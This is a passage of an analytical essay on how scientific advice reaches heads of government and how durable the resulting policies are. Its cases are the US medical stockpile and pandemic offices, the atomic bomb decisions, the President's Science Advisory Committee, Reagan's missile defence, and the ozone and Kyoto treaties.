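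- Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in genetics who had pressed for civilian biodefence for years
- Venter
- Lucille Shapiro, a geneticist at Stanford
- Thomas Monath, a vice president of the vaccine company OraVax
- Jerome Hauer, New York City's head of emergency management
- Barbara Rosenberg, of the Federation of American Scientists

The secretaries of defence and health, the attorney general and the director of the CIA also came. USIS's *Clinton Leads Discussion of Genetics & Biological Weapons* (1998), a government news report, cites Clinton's press secretary as saying that the president had wanted a thorough briefing on the subject. But the press secretary also told reporters that the meeting was not designed to make decisions and had produced no specific plan (White House briefing transcript, 1998).

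Clarke's staff had chosen the guests with advice from Lederberg, Young and Venter. As in 1976, people who favoured action helped to pick the panel, and it mostly agreed with them. The staff could easily have found sceptics. In 1997 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had reported that intelligence agencies still thought terrorists preferred bombs. Paul Pillar, of the CIA's counterterrorism centre, believed that the focus on exotic weapons was drawing resources from more likely threats. None of the seven guests represented either view. Rosenberg argued for stronger international inspections, which the White House had named as a topic for the meeting, but Wright found that Clinton and his advisers paid more attention to the case for domestic spending.

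Some of the experts had money at stake. OraVax was in financial trouble and was seeking a Pentagon subcontract for smallpox vaccine, and Venter argued for federal support for the kind of gene sequencing he was pioneering. Wright concludes that every expert but Rosenberg eventually benefited through companies with biodefence contracts. These ties do not show that the advice was wrong, since people who know how to make vaccines often work for companies that sell them. But a panel with fewer such ties would have been more convincing evidence of expert opinion.

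In January 1999 Clinton thanked Lederberg for bringing the panel, "because I then had experts to cite for my concern" (Clinton 1999, *Remarks at the National Academy of Sciences*). He joked that until then people might have thought he was reading too many novels, and said he had been nagging his national security adviser about the subject for most of six years. A member of the national security staff also told Wright that Clinton had probably made up his mind before the meeting.

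The briefing therefore did little to persuade Clinton, but it may have helped him to persuade others. The terrorism scholar Martha Crenshaw, quoted in TIME, wrote that Clinton was so impressed that he asked the experts to brief senior officials in the defence and health departments. The White House then moved quickly enough to surprise some Washington officials.

The experts probably influenced what Clinton asked for more than whether he acted. In the report he drafted after the meeting, Young first proposed spending about $100 million a year on civilian biodefence, but Lederberg insisted on at least five times as much. The final version recommended almost $2 billion over five years, including $420 million for a national stockpile of antibiotics and vaccines. On 22 May Clinton announced a four-part plan, which the White House's *Preparedness for a Biological Weapons Attack* (1998) describes: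 better disease surveillance, training and equipment for emergency workers, a civilian medical stockpile, and research on new medicines. The stockpile was not entirely the panel's idea, since an Institute of Medicine committee that included Lederberg had already recommended hospital stocks of antidotes in January.

### The stockpile's path into law

In October 1998 Congress gave the CDC $51 million for a stockpile, about an eighth of what the experts had asked for, but did not pass a law to create the programme. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *The Strategic National Stockpile* (2016), a health department lawyer said the CDC ran it under its general powers with yearly appropriations. For its first four years the stockpile depended on a budget line, much like Carter's carbon dioxide programme, and Congress could have closed it by leaving out the money.

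The CDC used the time to build a working stockpile, with medicines packed in air cargo containers and stored near transport hubs so that a shipment could reach any part of the country within twelve hours. It first used the stockpile after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and used it again after the anthrax letters that autumn. In 2002 Congress wrote the stockpile into law and required it to hold smallpox vaccine. The attacks explain the statute much better than the 1998 briefing does, but the briefing and the budget that followed had given Congress an existing programme to expand, which is quicker than starting a new one.

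Congress moved the stockpile to the new Department of Homeland Security and then, in 2004, back to the health department. The 2004 law also set up Project BioShield, a $5.6 billion fund to buy medicines for biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological attacks. From 2004 the stockpile received between $500 million and $625 million a year, roughly what successive presidents asked for. By 2016 its inventory was worth more than $7 billion. By BioShield's twentieth anniversary, products from 27 programmes it had supported had reached the stockpile, according to a panel in CSIS's *Twenty Years of Project BioShield*.

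The stockpile has outlasted every president since Clinton, so it easily passes the test of surviving a change of party. Its effectiveness has been mixed. In the 2009 flu pandemic it supplied 12.5 million courses of antiviral drugs and 85.1 million N95 respirators, the masks that filter out most airborne particles. Congress never paid to replace all the respirators. When Covid-19 arrived in 2020, the stockpile held about 12 million, while health officials thought the country might need billions in a year. For much of the previous decade, the stockpile had mainly bought protection against biological attack, the danger that worried Clinton's experts, even as the risk of a pandemic grew. Nearly half of its yearly budget went to anthrax vaccine.

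### Bush's influenza strategy, 2005

George W. Bush's interest in pandemics also came partly from a book. In the summer of 2005 he read *The Great Influenza*, John Barry's history of the 1918 pandemic, and told his homeland security adviser, Fran Townsend, that the country needed a national strategy. Reading a historian's book is not strictly a scientific briefing, but government health officials were also warning the White House about flu at the time.

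They had good reason. The H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed about sixty people in South-East Asia and was spreading to birds in Europe. Hurricane Katrina had struck New Orleans in August, and the slow federal response had made the administration look unprepared for disasters. In late September, before Bush had asked for anything, the Senate voted to add almost $4 billion for pandemic flu to a defence bill. The threat and pressure from Congress would probably have produced some programme without the book, but Bush's reading may explain why the White House wanted a comprehensive plan rather than just a purchase of drugs.

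On 1 November 2005 Bush announced the strategy at the National Institutes of Health and asked Congress for $7.1 billion. About $2.8 billion was for making vaccine in cell cultures, which can be faster than using eggs. He also wanted $1.2 billion for enough H5N1 vaccine to protect 20 million people, and $1 billion for antiviral drugs. By mid-2006 Congress had provided roughly $6.1 billion, nearly all of it as one-off emergency money.

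Congress passed two laws alongside the funding. The first, in December 2005, let the health secretary shield vaccine makers from most lawsuits in an emergency, which addressed the problem that had nearly stopped the 1976 programme. The second, a year later, created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) to pay for medicines with no ordinary market, and a senior health post to coordinate emergency preparedness.

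The strategy was first tested in April 2009, when a new H1N1 flu virus appeared three months after Barack Obama took office. The drugs and respirators bought with Bush's funding were ready, and the manufacturers had their legal protection. Officials also followed the main lesson of 1976, ordering vaccine first and deciding separately whether to use it. But the factories still relied mostly on eggs, and most of the vaccine came after the autumn wave had peaked. The first American plant to make cell-based flu vaccine did not get its licence until 2014.

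By 2020 the emergency money had long since run out and much of the equipment had been used up. The flu antivirals did not work against a coronavirus. BARDA was the most valuable remaining part of the strategy, and it channelled billions of dollars to the companies that made Covid-19 vaccines. The law still provides for BARDA but does not protect its projects. In August 2025 the health department cancelled 22 of BARDA's investments in mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million.

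### The White House pandemic offices

Presidents have repeatedly opened and closed White House offices for health emergencies. In 1998 Clinton's National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates security policy for the president, added an adviser on health threats, Kenneth Bernard. Bush's team dropped the post in 2001, then brought Bernard back to work on biodefence after the anthrax attacks. Obama merged the biodefence office into the wider NSC staff in 2009.

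The Ebola epidemic in West Africa made Obama reverse course. In 2014 he appointed a temporary coordinator, Ron Klain, and in 2016 the NSC set up a permanent directorate for global health security and biodefence. Donald Trump kept it for more than a year. In May 2018 his national security adviser, John Bolton, merged it with the staff working on weapons proliferation, and the directorate's head, Timothy Ziemer, left the government.

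Former officials still disagree about how much this mattered. Beth Cameron, the directorate's first head, argued that its closure left the White House without a senior official whose only job was to spot outbreaks and push the agencies to act. Tim Morrison, who led the merged directorate, replied that the experts kept doing the same work in a leaner organisation. Cameron is probably right that an official with a single responsibility can more easily get the president's attention. But NSC staff raised the alarm about Covid-19 in January 2020, and some of the worst early failures, such as the CDC's faulty test kits, happened in the agencies. It is hard to say how much better the response would have been with the directorate in place.

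Joe Biden restored the directorate the day after he took office in 2021. In December 2022, Congress tried to stop the cycle by using a large spending bill to create an Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy within the Executive Office of the President, with a director to advise the president and coordinate the agencies. The office opened in the summer of 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a physician and retired Air Force general.

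When Trump returned in January 2025, Friedrichs left and Trump did not name a successor. By the middle of the year the office had almost no staff, although Congress had not repealed the law that created it. Gerald Parker, who led biosecurity work at the NSC, resigned in July. The White House has still made policy on biological risk, including the July 2026 rules on gain-of-function research, but only by executive order.

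### Why the stockpile outlasted the offices

The staff of a White House office change with each administration, so the office stops working if a president doesn't appoint new people. Closing the stockpile, by contrast, would mean cancelling contracts, dismissing permanent staff and disposing of billions of dollars' worth of drugs. Hospitals, state health departments and the drug companies that have sold to it for more than twenty years would object. This fits Patashnik's finding that American reforms tend to last when people have made investments that depend on them. The companies' interest also has a drawback, since it helps to explain why so much of the budget went on anthrax vaccine.

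The stockpile's drugs are useful even if the president has never thought about pandemics, whereas an advisory office is useful only if the president, or at least a senior aide, wants its advice. Each new president has also wanted to organise the White House staff in his own way, partly to distinguish himself from his predecessor. As a result, interest in the offices has risen after outbreaks and attacks and faded between them.

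The 2022 statute was not enough, and the stockpile's history suggests that a statute was not strictly necessary at first either, because the stockpile survived for four years on appropriations alone. The law that authorises much of the country's emergency medical preparedness expired in September 2023, and the CSIS panel worried about the uncertainty. Congress still gave the stockpile about $980 million for 2024. Regular funding for a working programme seems to have protected the stockpile better than the wording of the law did.

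This comparison covers only two kinds of body, and the offices had an unusual weakness because they sat so close to the president. The 2022 law also has some value while the office is empty, because a future president can fill the office without a new vote in Congress, and members of Congress can point out that the administration is not carrying out the law. Congress could have made the law harder to ignore by placing the office in an agency with permanent staff, or by requiring the office to publish an annual assessment to which the administration had to reply. Britain's Climate Change Committee has permanent staff, and the government must respond to its reports. A body outside the White House would be more likely to exist when an outbreak began, but it would probably have less influence on the president in the first days.

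## Nuclear weapons and missile defence: scientists with direct access to leaders

When Gerald Ford wanted outside scientists to judge the swine flu plan, his staff had to find them in two days, because Richard Nixon had abolished the White House's standing committee of scientists three years earlier. That committee owed much of its status to nuclear weapons, a field in which scientists have had unusually good access to heads of government since 1939. Access did not guarantee influence, and Churchill and Roosevelt both rejected the case Niels Bohr put to them in 1944. Edward Teller promised Ronald Reagan a weapon that never worked, but the missile defence programme Reagan announced soon afterwards still receives billions of dollars a year under another name.

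### Einstein's letter and the MAUD report

In early 1939 physicists learned that a uranium atom can split when a neutron hits it, releasing energy and more neutrons that might split other atoms. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, feared that Germany would use this chain reaction to build a bomb. He helped Albert Einstein, who already knew the Roosevelts, write to the president. The letter, dated 2 August, suggested that one bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port but might be too heavy for an aircraft.

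Alexander Sachs, an economist who advised Roosevelt informally, agreed to deliver Einstein's letter, but war broke out in Europe and he did not see the president until 11 October. According to the Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter*, Sachs presented the main points aloud, and Roosevelt was noncommittal and worried about finding the money. Roosevelt became convinced over breakfast the next day. The FDR Library's *Found in the Archives* (2011) quotes his order to his military adviser: "This requires action."

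Roosevelt took limited action, setting up a committee under Lyman Briggs, the head of the Bureau of Standards, with one officer each from the Army and the Navy. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official history of 1945, records that the Army and Navy provided the committee's first $6,000 in February 1940. By November 1941 the government had approved sixteen uranium projects worth about $300,000 in total, while a single radar laboratory had a budget of several million dollars.

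Scientists in Britain changed the scale of the effort. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees there, calculated that a bomb would need far less uranium than most physicists assumed. A government committee code-named MAUD followed up on their work and reported in July 1941. It estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form that splits most easily, would make an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry such a bomb, and that it could be ready in about two years, according to the Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report*. The bomb took about twice that long.

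The report reached Vannevar Bush, who ran the American government's wartime research, and the British physicist Mark Oliphant pressed its conclusions on American colleagues that summer. On 9 October Bush briefed Roosevelt on the British findings and stressed how uncertain they were. Roosevelt told him to move quickly but not to start production without permission. An American review then estimated that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium and that separating it would cost $50–100 million. The Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* describes how Roosevelt returned the review with a handwritten "OK" in January 1942, six weeks after Pearl Harbor. He approved full production that June.

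Historians disagree about how much the Einstein letter mattered. Stoff, in *The "Einstein Letter"*, calls it a tipping point. Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, doubts that the outcome would have been very different without it. He notes that Roosevelt had already heard about fission, and that by early 1941 the uranium committee had concluded that nobody was likely to build a bomb soon. He says the letter became so famous because the government slipped copies into many early printings of Smyth's history, since few people could object to a bomb that a well-known pacifist had recommended.

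Wellerstein's case is stronger. The letter got Roosevelt's attention, but it described a possibility, and he funded a small study of it. The MAUD report gave a size, a method and a date for a bomb, and it reached him through an official who had the staff to act on it. But Bush's October meeting was also a scientific briefing, so the history suggests that Roosevelt responded more readily to a specific plan than to a warning, not that briefings were unimportant.

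### Bohr's meetings with Churchill and Roosevelt

Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist and the most respected figure in his field after Einstein, escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943. The British took him to see the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb. He expected the wartime alliance with the Soviet Union to end in an arms race, and he wanted Churchill and Roosevelt to approach Stalin privately about joint control before anyone used the bomb.

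*Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans, 2009) shows from British archives that senior officials organised much of Bohr's campaign, though he is usually portrayed as a lone idealist. John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British atomic project, had studied the chemistry of uranium and seems to have raised international control with Bohr, rather than the other way round. In March 1944 Anderson sent Churchill a blunt memo arguing that the alternative to international control was an arms race, and asking him to tell the cabinet about the bomb. Churchill wrote in the margin, "What can they do about it?" After Churchill refused again in April, Anderson and his colleagues tried sending Bohr to see him.

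The meeting on 16 May lasted half an hour and went badly. Bohr mumbled, and one of his supporters had already worried about his "inarticulate whisper". Churchill kept interrupting to talk to his science adviser, Lord Cherwell, about other things. He agreed to let Bohr send him a letter so long as it was not about politics. In *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (1944), Bohr first reported on the project's progress, then returned to politics anyway, warning that the weapon would change relations between nations.

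Roosevelt was much friendlier when they met on 26 August, and Bohr left encouraged, though he seems to have mistaken friendliness for agreement. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944) records that in September the president was "very much disturbed" about security and wanted to know whether Bohr was trustworthy. Bush thought that Bohr wanted the British and Americans to keep control of the bomb after the war, which was nearly the opposite of what Bohr had proposed.

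By then Roosevelt and Churchill had already rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb in order to reach an international agreement. They did so in a short agreement at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, on 18 or 19 September. They also wanted enquiries into Bohr, to ensure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians", according to the text in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire* (1944). Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, argued in The New York Review of Books that they had misunderstood Bohr, who wanted a private talk with Stalin first and a public announcement only later.

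A clearer speaker might have avoided the misunderstanding but probably would not have changed Churchill's mind. Anderson's memo was clear, Churchill respected him, and Cherwell supported the proposal, yet Churchill refused and gave little reason. Hymans thinks Churchill wanted above all to bind Britain to the United States and didn't grasp how different the new weapon was. Roosevelt's position is harder to judge because he rarely explained himself.

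Bohr's idea returned in 1946, when the United States proposed international control of atomic energy at the United Nations, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms. An earlier approach might have done better, as Bohr believed, though Soviet spies had already told Stalin about the project and he had little reason to trust an offer of openness. Neither of Bohr's two meetings with the most powerful leaders in the West led to a policy.

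### The President's Science Advisory Committee

In November 1957, weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, Eisenhower moved an existing panel of scientists into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC). Its first chairman, James Killian, and his successor, George Kistiakowsky, had easy access to Eisenhower and regularly attended the National Security Council, according to a file at the Ford Library. In *Advice and Dissent*, Primack and von Hippel (1974) describe the committee's main purpose as a check on the sometimes self-serving advice of government agencies. Several hundred scientists worked on its specialist panels.

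The test ban shows how this check could work. In June 1957 Teller, a physicist who had led the push for the hydrogen bomb, visited Eisenhower with two colleagues and told him that a few more years of testing would give the United States bombs with almost no radioactive fallout. This made Eisenhower hesitate about a ban. By the following April, he had scientists of his own in PSAC who could dispute the laboratories' claims. They advised him that month that a ban would favour the United States, and he suspended American tests that autumn.

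Eisenhower did not get a test-ban treaty, and he regarded that as a great failure. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, and the United States followed. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, wanted to ban all tests, but seismologists could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States therefore asked for inspections on Soviet territory, and the two sides never agreed on the number. The treaty of August 1963 banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance.

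The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty has been in force for more than sixty years, although underground testing continued for decades. Scientists on the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) had worked out what each side could monitor, and this shaped the treaty's limits. Its timing probably owed more to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and to public fear of fallout.

### Why Nixon abolished the committee

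In 1969 Nixon asked Congress for money for Safeguard, a system to shoot down incoming missiles. Former members of PSAC and former science advisers testified against it, and Safeguard survived the Senate that August only on a tied vote. One senator said he could not find any former presidential science adviser who supported it. *My Seven Decades of Science “Advising”*, a talk by the physicist Richard Garwin, lists the 1968 article in which he and Hans Bethe summarised for the public the missile-defence physics they had worked on in PSAC's panels.

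Garwin also chaired a review for Nixon in early 1969 that recommended ending government support for a planned supersonic airliner. The White House kept the review secret. When Congressman Henry Reuss asked about it, Nixon's science adviser replied that it would be unfortunate to give the impression that the review was "highly critical". *Advice and Dissent* calls this reply an evident attempt to deceive Reuss. Garwin testified against the aircraft before Congress, which cancelled it in 1971.

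In the autumn of 1972, PSAC met to discuss how to improve its relations with the president and learned that it no longer existed. "We've been fired," the physicist Luis Alvarez told Guy Stever, who arrived as the members were leaving. In January 1973 Nixon also abolished the office that supported the committee and gave many of its functions to the National Science Foundation, which Stever ran. Congress did not object within the sixty days it had to do so.

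Stever (2002), in *In War and Peace*, accepts that the public opposition was the immediate reason but thinks that explanation is too simple on its own. Under Kennedy, the National Security Council's staff had grown and taken over the defence questions on which PSAC had built its reputation. The scientists' agenda spread to food, pollution and energy, where the answers were less definite and the politics more complicated. Lyndon Johnson's White House had also lost confidence in the scientists during the Vietnam War.

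Nixon's complaint was reasonable. A president must be able to ask for advice without having it used against him in testimony, and an adviser who campaigns in public makes the next president less willing to ask. But the critics had judged the projects well. The only Safeguard base operated for a few months in 1975 and 1976 before Congress closed it, and the European supersonic airliner, Concorde, never repaid its development costs.

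Any president could have closed PSAC, because it had no legal protection. But it lasted fifteen years and through two changes of party, longer than most White House offices. A committee that Congress protected might have had less influence, since Eisenhower listened to Killian partly because he had chosen him. NASA, which PSAC helped create in 1958, long outlived the committee.

Scientists soon asked for the arrangement back. In an August 1974 letter held at the Ford Library, the president of the National Academy of Sciences told Ford's counsel that most informed people thought the existing system insufficient. In 1976 Congress created the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy by statute, and every president since has kept it. But the statute doesn't ensure that presidents use the office. Donald Trump left the director's post empty for nearly two years after taking office in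 2017.

### Teller, Reagan and missile defence

Reagan had met Teller in 1967, when as governor of California he toured the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which Teller had helped to found. By 1982 Livermore was working on Excalibur, a design for a nuclear bomb in orbit surrounded by rods that would turn its X-rays into laser beams. Each rod would aim at a different missile, so one bomb might destroy dozens. The evidence that the laser could work came mainly from one underground test in 1980.

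In the summer of 1982 Teller complained on television that he had not had a chance to speak to Reagan, and wrote to him that a new kind of nuclear weapon could replace mutual destruction with "assured survival". They met on 14 September, and Reagan called the idea exciting in his diary. On 23 March 1983 Reagan announced a research programme to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete", in a speech that did not mention X-ray lasers.

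William Broad, a *New York Times* reporter, argued in *Teller's War* (1992) that Teller's exaggerated claims did much to sell the idea to Reagan. Donald Baucom, the programme's official historian, emphasised a meeting on 11 February 1983 at which the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended more work on missile defence. Frances FitzGerald, in *Way Out There in the Blue* (2000), gave more weight to domestic politics, especially the nuclear freeze movement, and to Reagan's staff.

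Reagan was interested in missile defence before the 1982 meeting. In 1979 he visited the military's warning centre in Colorado and was troubled to learn that the United States could track a missile but not stop it. The selection problem is therefore serious. But Teller had been telling him since 1967 that defence was possible, and Teller also had lunch in January 1983 with the admiral who argued for it at the Joint Chiefs' meeting. Teller probably did more to convince Reagan and others that the technology was close than to make Reagan want it.

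Teller's claims became bolder after the speech. In December 1984 he wrote to one of Reagan's arms control advisers that a laser the size of an executive desk could destroy the entire Soviet force of land-based missiles. Roy Woodruff, who ran Livermore's weapons work, had written a letter to correct earlier claims, but the laboratory's director would not let him send it. Other scientists found that some of the laser measurements were unreliable because the detectors had made the beam look brighter than it was. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society concluded that every proposed beam weapon needed to improve at least a hundredfold before anyone could seriously consider it. The government ended the X-ray laser project in 1992.

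Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative spent about $30 billion by 1993 without deploying a missile defence. Bill Clinton's administration then renamed the organisation and refocused it on smaller threats. Its successor, the Missile Defense Agency, has lately received around $10 billion a year. It runs interceptors in Alaska and California that are meant to stop a few missiles from a country such as North Korea. They have hit their targets in a little over half of tests. In 2025 Trump ordered a new national shield that would again include weapons in space.

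A doubtful claim can therefore help to start spending that lasts for decades. The programme meets every test of durability except effect, since nobody has made nuclear missiles obsolete. Laboratories and contractors in many states depended on the money, and their support, the kind Patashnik found behind lasting reforms, kept the programme going whether or not the original claim was true.

The programme's defenders make some good points. Most of the money went to sensors, rockets and other research, and only a small share to Teller's laser. The work also contributed to interceptors that destroy missiles by hitting them, which have proved useful against shorter-range weapons. Some defenders argue that the programme pushed Soviet leaders towards arms control, but the evidence is mixed. Mikhail Gorbachev's scientists told him that cheap countermeasures could defeat such a system, and the dispute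 over the programme prevented an agreement on deep cuts to nuclear arsenals at the 1986 Reykjavik summit.

### Briefers with a stake

Teller wanted money for a laboratory he had founded, and most other scientists who brief leaders also want something. Szilard needed funds for experiments and had patented the chain reaction, a patent discussed in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (Grace, 2014). Bush ran the organisation that would spend the uranium money. PSAC argued for government spending on science. Company heads who brief leaders on AI sell the technology they describe.

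A rule that leaders should ignore such people would have excluded Szilard, who was right. Independent reviewers also make mistakes, as when the American uranium committee was too pessimistic about the bomb. Roosevelt suspected Bohr even though Bohr had no financial interest in his proposal.

A better safeguard is to have other scientists check the claim before the leader commits large sums. Bush asked an American committee to test the British figures, and Roosevelt saw its report before he approved a bomb project. Reagan announced his goal first, and the most thorough public review of the beam weapons came four years later. Weapons and Warfare's *The Iron Triangle*, an unsigned history, attributes the lack of doubts reaching Reagan to the absence of a PSAC. This explanation is only partly convincing, because his science adviser, George Keyworth, had a council of outside scientists. But Keyworth,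 whom Teller had recommended for the job, learned about the speech only days beforehand and then supported it publicly. A review in the autumn of 1982 would have taken a few months, though Reagan wanted a defence so much that he might have given the speech anyway.

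## Comparing treaties: why ozone policy lasted and climate policy struggled

Independent reviewers can tell a leader whether a scientific warning is sound, but a sound warning does not always lead to strong policy. Climate scientists' forecasts have held up well, yet governments adopted much weaker controls on greenhouse gases than on CFCs.

Scholars usually compare the Montreal Protocol of 1987, on ozone, with the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty that governments adopted ten years later. Kyoto required industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level, on average, from 2008 to 2012. It set no limits for developing countries, and the United States never ratified it.

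In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) lists what ozone depletion and climate change have in common. The gases that cause them stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, no country can solve either problem alone, rich countries caused most of the damage, and the United States was probably the most important participant in both negotiations. Scholars have proposed four main explanations for the different results: influential experts, good scientific assessments, low costs, and a treaty design that made it expensive to stay out.

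### A network of experts

In his *Introduction* (1992) to a journal issue on the subject, Peter Haas defined an epistemic community as a group whose members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and favoured policies. In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), from the same issue, he argued that such a community formed around ozone. Its members collected information, passed it to governments and manufacturers, and helped both work out their policies. Haas credited them with affecting the timing and strictness of the controls, mostly through their influence on the United States and on DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs.

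This claim is hard to test because of who counts as a member of the community. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart of the network as Haas described it, lists scientists such as Sherwood Rowland, Robert Watson and Joseph Farman, but also John Negroponte and Richard Benedick, the diplomats who pressed for the treaty inside the State Department. If the community includes those officials, it influenced American policy almost by definition.

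A version of the theory that covers only scientists does not fit Britain very well. Farman's team discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, but the British government still resisted deep cuts. According to research that Sunstein cites, it changed its position after public opinion shifted and ICI, the British producer, saw that it could profit from substitutes.

The climate treaty had a network of experts too. Watson chaired the IPCC from 1997 to 2002. Experts helped get both problems onto the agenda, and they may explain why governments acted when they did. But since both treaties had such a network, having one can't explain why one treaty was so much stronger than the other.

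### Assessments that people used

*Protecting the Ozone Layer* (Parson, 2003) focuses on the scientists' reports and argues that most of the early ones had little effect. Their estimates kept changing, which made them easy to dismiss. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual loss of ozone at more than 16% in 1979 and at only 2 to 4% in 1984. Each government could also favor its own experts.

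In 1986 NASA, the World Meteorological Organization and other bodies published a much larger international review, which concluded that continued growth in CFC use would cause large losses of ozone. The review gave negotiators a common account of the science just before serious talks began that December, though it did not explain the Antarctic hole.

Climate negotiators also had an authoritative assessment at the right time. The IPCC published its first report two years before the 1992 convention and its second two years before Kyoto. The convention set no binding emissions limits, and Kyoto set only modest ones. Parson's argument about timing therefore explains how an assessment can help, but not why the climate treaties were weaker.

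His argument about technology better explains the difference. The Montreal Protocol has three assessment panels, which cover science, environmental effects, and technology and economics, according to UNEP's *Assessment Panels*. Many members of the technology panel and its committees came from companies that made or used the chemicals. They could judge what was feasible better than civil servants, and they had a reason to take part because they learned how other firms were solving the same problems. Governments could then set a deadline knowing that replacements would exist, and each deadline enlarged the market for replacements.

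Controls on halons, the chemicals in some fire extinguishers, tightened quickly. In 1987 halons seemed so hard to replace that the Montreal Protocol only froze their use from 1992. Fire-protection specialists then found that people released much of the gas in tests, training and leaks rather than on fires. In 1992 governments agreed to end production in rich countries by the start of 1994.

Industry experts may exaggerate the difficulty of giving up a product they sell. The Montreal Protocol's committees reduced this problem by including firms that only bought the chemicals and wanted a secure supply of substitutes. The IPCC also assesses technology, but it covers all of energy, transport and farming, so no committee of engineers could find a replacement for each use of fossil fuels in a few years.

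*Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments* (Clark, Mitchell and Cash, 2006) introduces a broader comparison from a multi-year research project. Each researcher first studied a case to see why some assessments had much more influence than others. After a review halfway through, they returned to their cases with the new ideas that the process of making an assessment matters more than the report and that good science is not enough. The book's nine case studies range from climate reports and international biosafety talks to farmers in Zimbabwe deciding what to plant after a rainfall forecast.

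The project found that people use an assessment when they consider it salient (relevant to a decision they face), credible (scientifically trustworthy) and legitimate (produced by a fair process that took account of their concerns). All three seemed necessary, but together they were not sufficient. Trying to improve one can harm another. *From science to policy* (Cash and Clark, 2001) gives the example of the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which had authors from more than 80 countries, but they worked independently of the treaty they hoped to inform. Working this way can give an assessment scientific independence but lose the attention of the governments it was meant for.

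Clark and colleagues say they meant to develop propositions rather than test them, and none of the nine chapters is about ozone. Two chapters, on climate and on acid rain in Central and Eastern Europe, attribute much of the growth in assessments' influence to political changes rather than to better assessments. The project also defined assessments as public, which excludes private advice to a leader, so its results apply more directly to standing assessment bodies than to scientific briefings. A prime minister may trust a private adviser for personal reasons that would not persuade other governments.

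### What each treaty would have cost the United States

Sunstein's own explanation is that the United States did what it thought was good for Americans. He compares the costs and benefits that prominent analysts expected at the time:

| Policy | Benefits to the US ($ billion) | Costs to the US ($ billion) | Net ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, with other countries | 3,575 | 21 | +3,554 |
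| Montreal's cuts by the US alone | 1,373 | 21 | +1,352 |
| Kyoto, with other countries | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Kyoto's cuts by the US alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

The Montreal figures are in 1985 dollars and come from the Environmental Protection Agency, which projected more than five million American skin cancer deaths by 2165 without controls and about 200,000 with a 50% cut in CFCs. The Kyoto figures are in 1990 dollars and come from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, who expected the treaty to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100, largely because emissions from developing countries would keep growing.

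On these figures, cutting CFCs made sense for the United States even if no other country did so. The United States still had a strong reason to want a treaty, because the agency expected the ozone layer to shrink by 50% by 2100 without controls, by 49% if only the United States acted, and by 1.2% under the international agreement.

Politicians' behaviour fits this account. Reagan was not known for caring about the environment, but he backed a strong ozone treaty, and the Senate ratified it unanimously. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the economy or exempt developing countries from commitments. Having a well-informed leader in the White House was not enough to get the Kyoto agreement ratified. Vice President Al Gore knew the science well and helped to bring the agreement about, but he then said that the administration would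 not submit it for ratification without "meaningful participation" by developing countries.

European governments made similar calculations. By 1997 Germany's emissions had already fallen 10% below the 1990 level, after the collapse of East German industry, and Britain's had fallen 5%. Each country's target at Kyoto was an 8% cut. Russia promised only not to exceed its 1990 level, and its emissions were already 30% below that.

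Sunstein's precise numbers are less reliable than the general pattern. Nordhaus and Boyer published their book in 2000, so senators could not have used it in 1997, and Sunstein claims only that they had a rough sense of the costs. The cost estimates also ranged from $91 billion to $852 billion, depending on how freely countries could trade emission permits. Even the lowest figure was more than seven times the estimated benefit to the United States. Economists disagreed more about whether Kyoto would benefit the world as a whole. Sunstein's figures imply a net loss for the world, while Barrett (1998), in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*, concluded that total benefits should exceed costs if countries made the cuts cheaply.

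Other critics accepted the comparison but thought it incomplete. Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, replied that Sunstein had given too little weight to the fact that climate change has many more causes than ozone depletion and requires many more measures. Orszag and Dinan (2008), of the Congressional Budget Office, agreed that a global system of incentives would make cuts cheaper, but doubted that it would change which countries benefited. The uneven distribution of benefits is a serious obstacle. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that 2.5°C of warming would cost India about 4.9% of its national income, the United States 0.45% and China 0.22%, so the largest emitters had relatively little to lose.

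Costs can also change, and companies have a lot of control over them. DuPont supported an international freeze on CFCs in 1986, around the time it made progress on substitutes. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, argues that the usual story, in which governments regulate and firms then innovate, misses the power firms have through their technology. Falling costs have not been enough to make climate policy last so far. Solar panels are far cheaper than they were in 1997, but the United States has joined and left the Paris Agreement twice. One reason may be that cheap solar power does not benefit the owners of coal mines and oil wells, whereas DuPont could sell the replacement for its own product.

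### Trade restrictions and payments

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that an environmental treaty must persuade countries to join, make them comply, and require large changes. Achieving only one or two of these is easy, because governments will readily sign a treaty that requires nothing of them.

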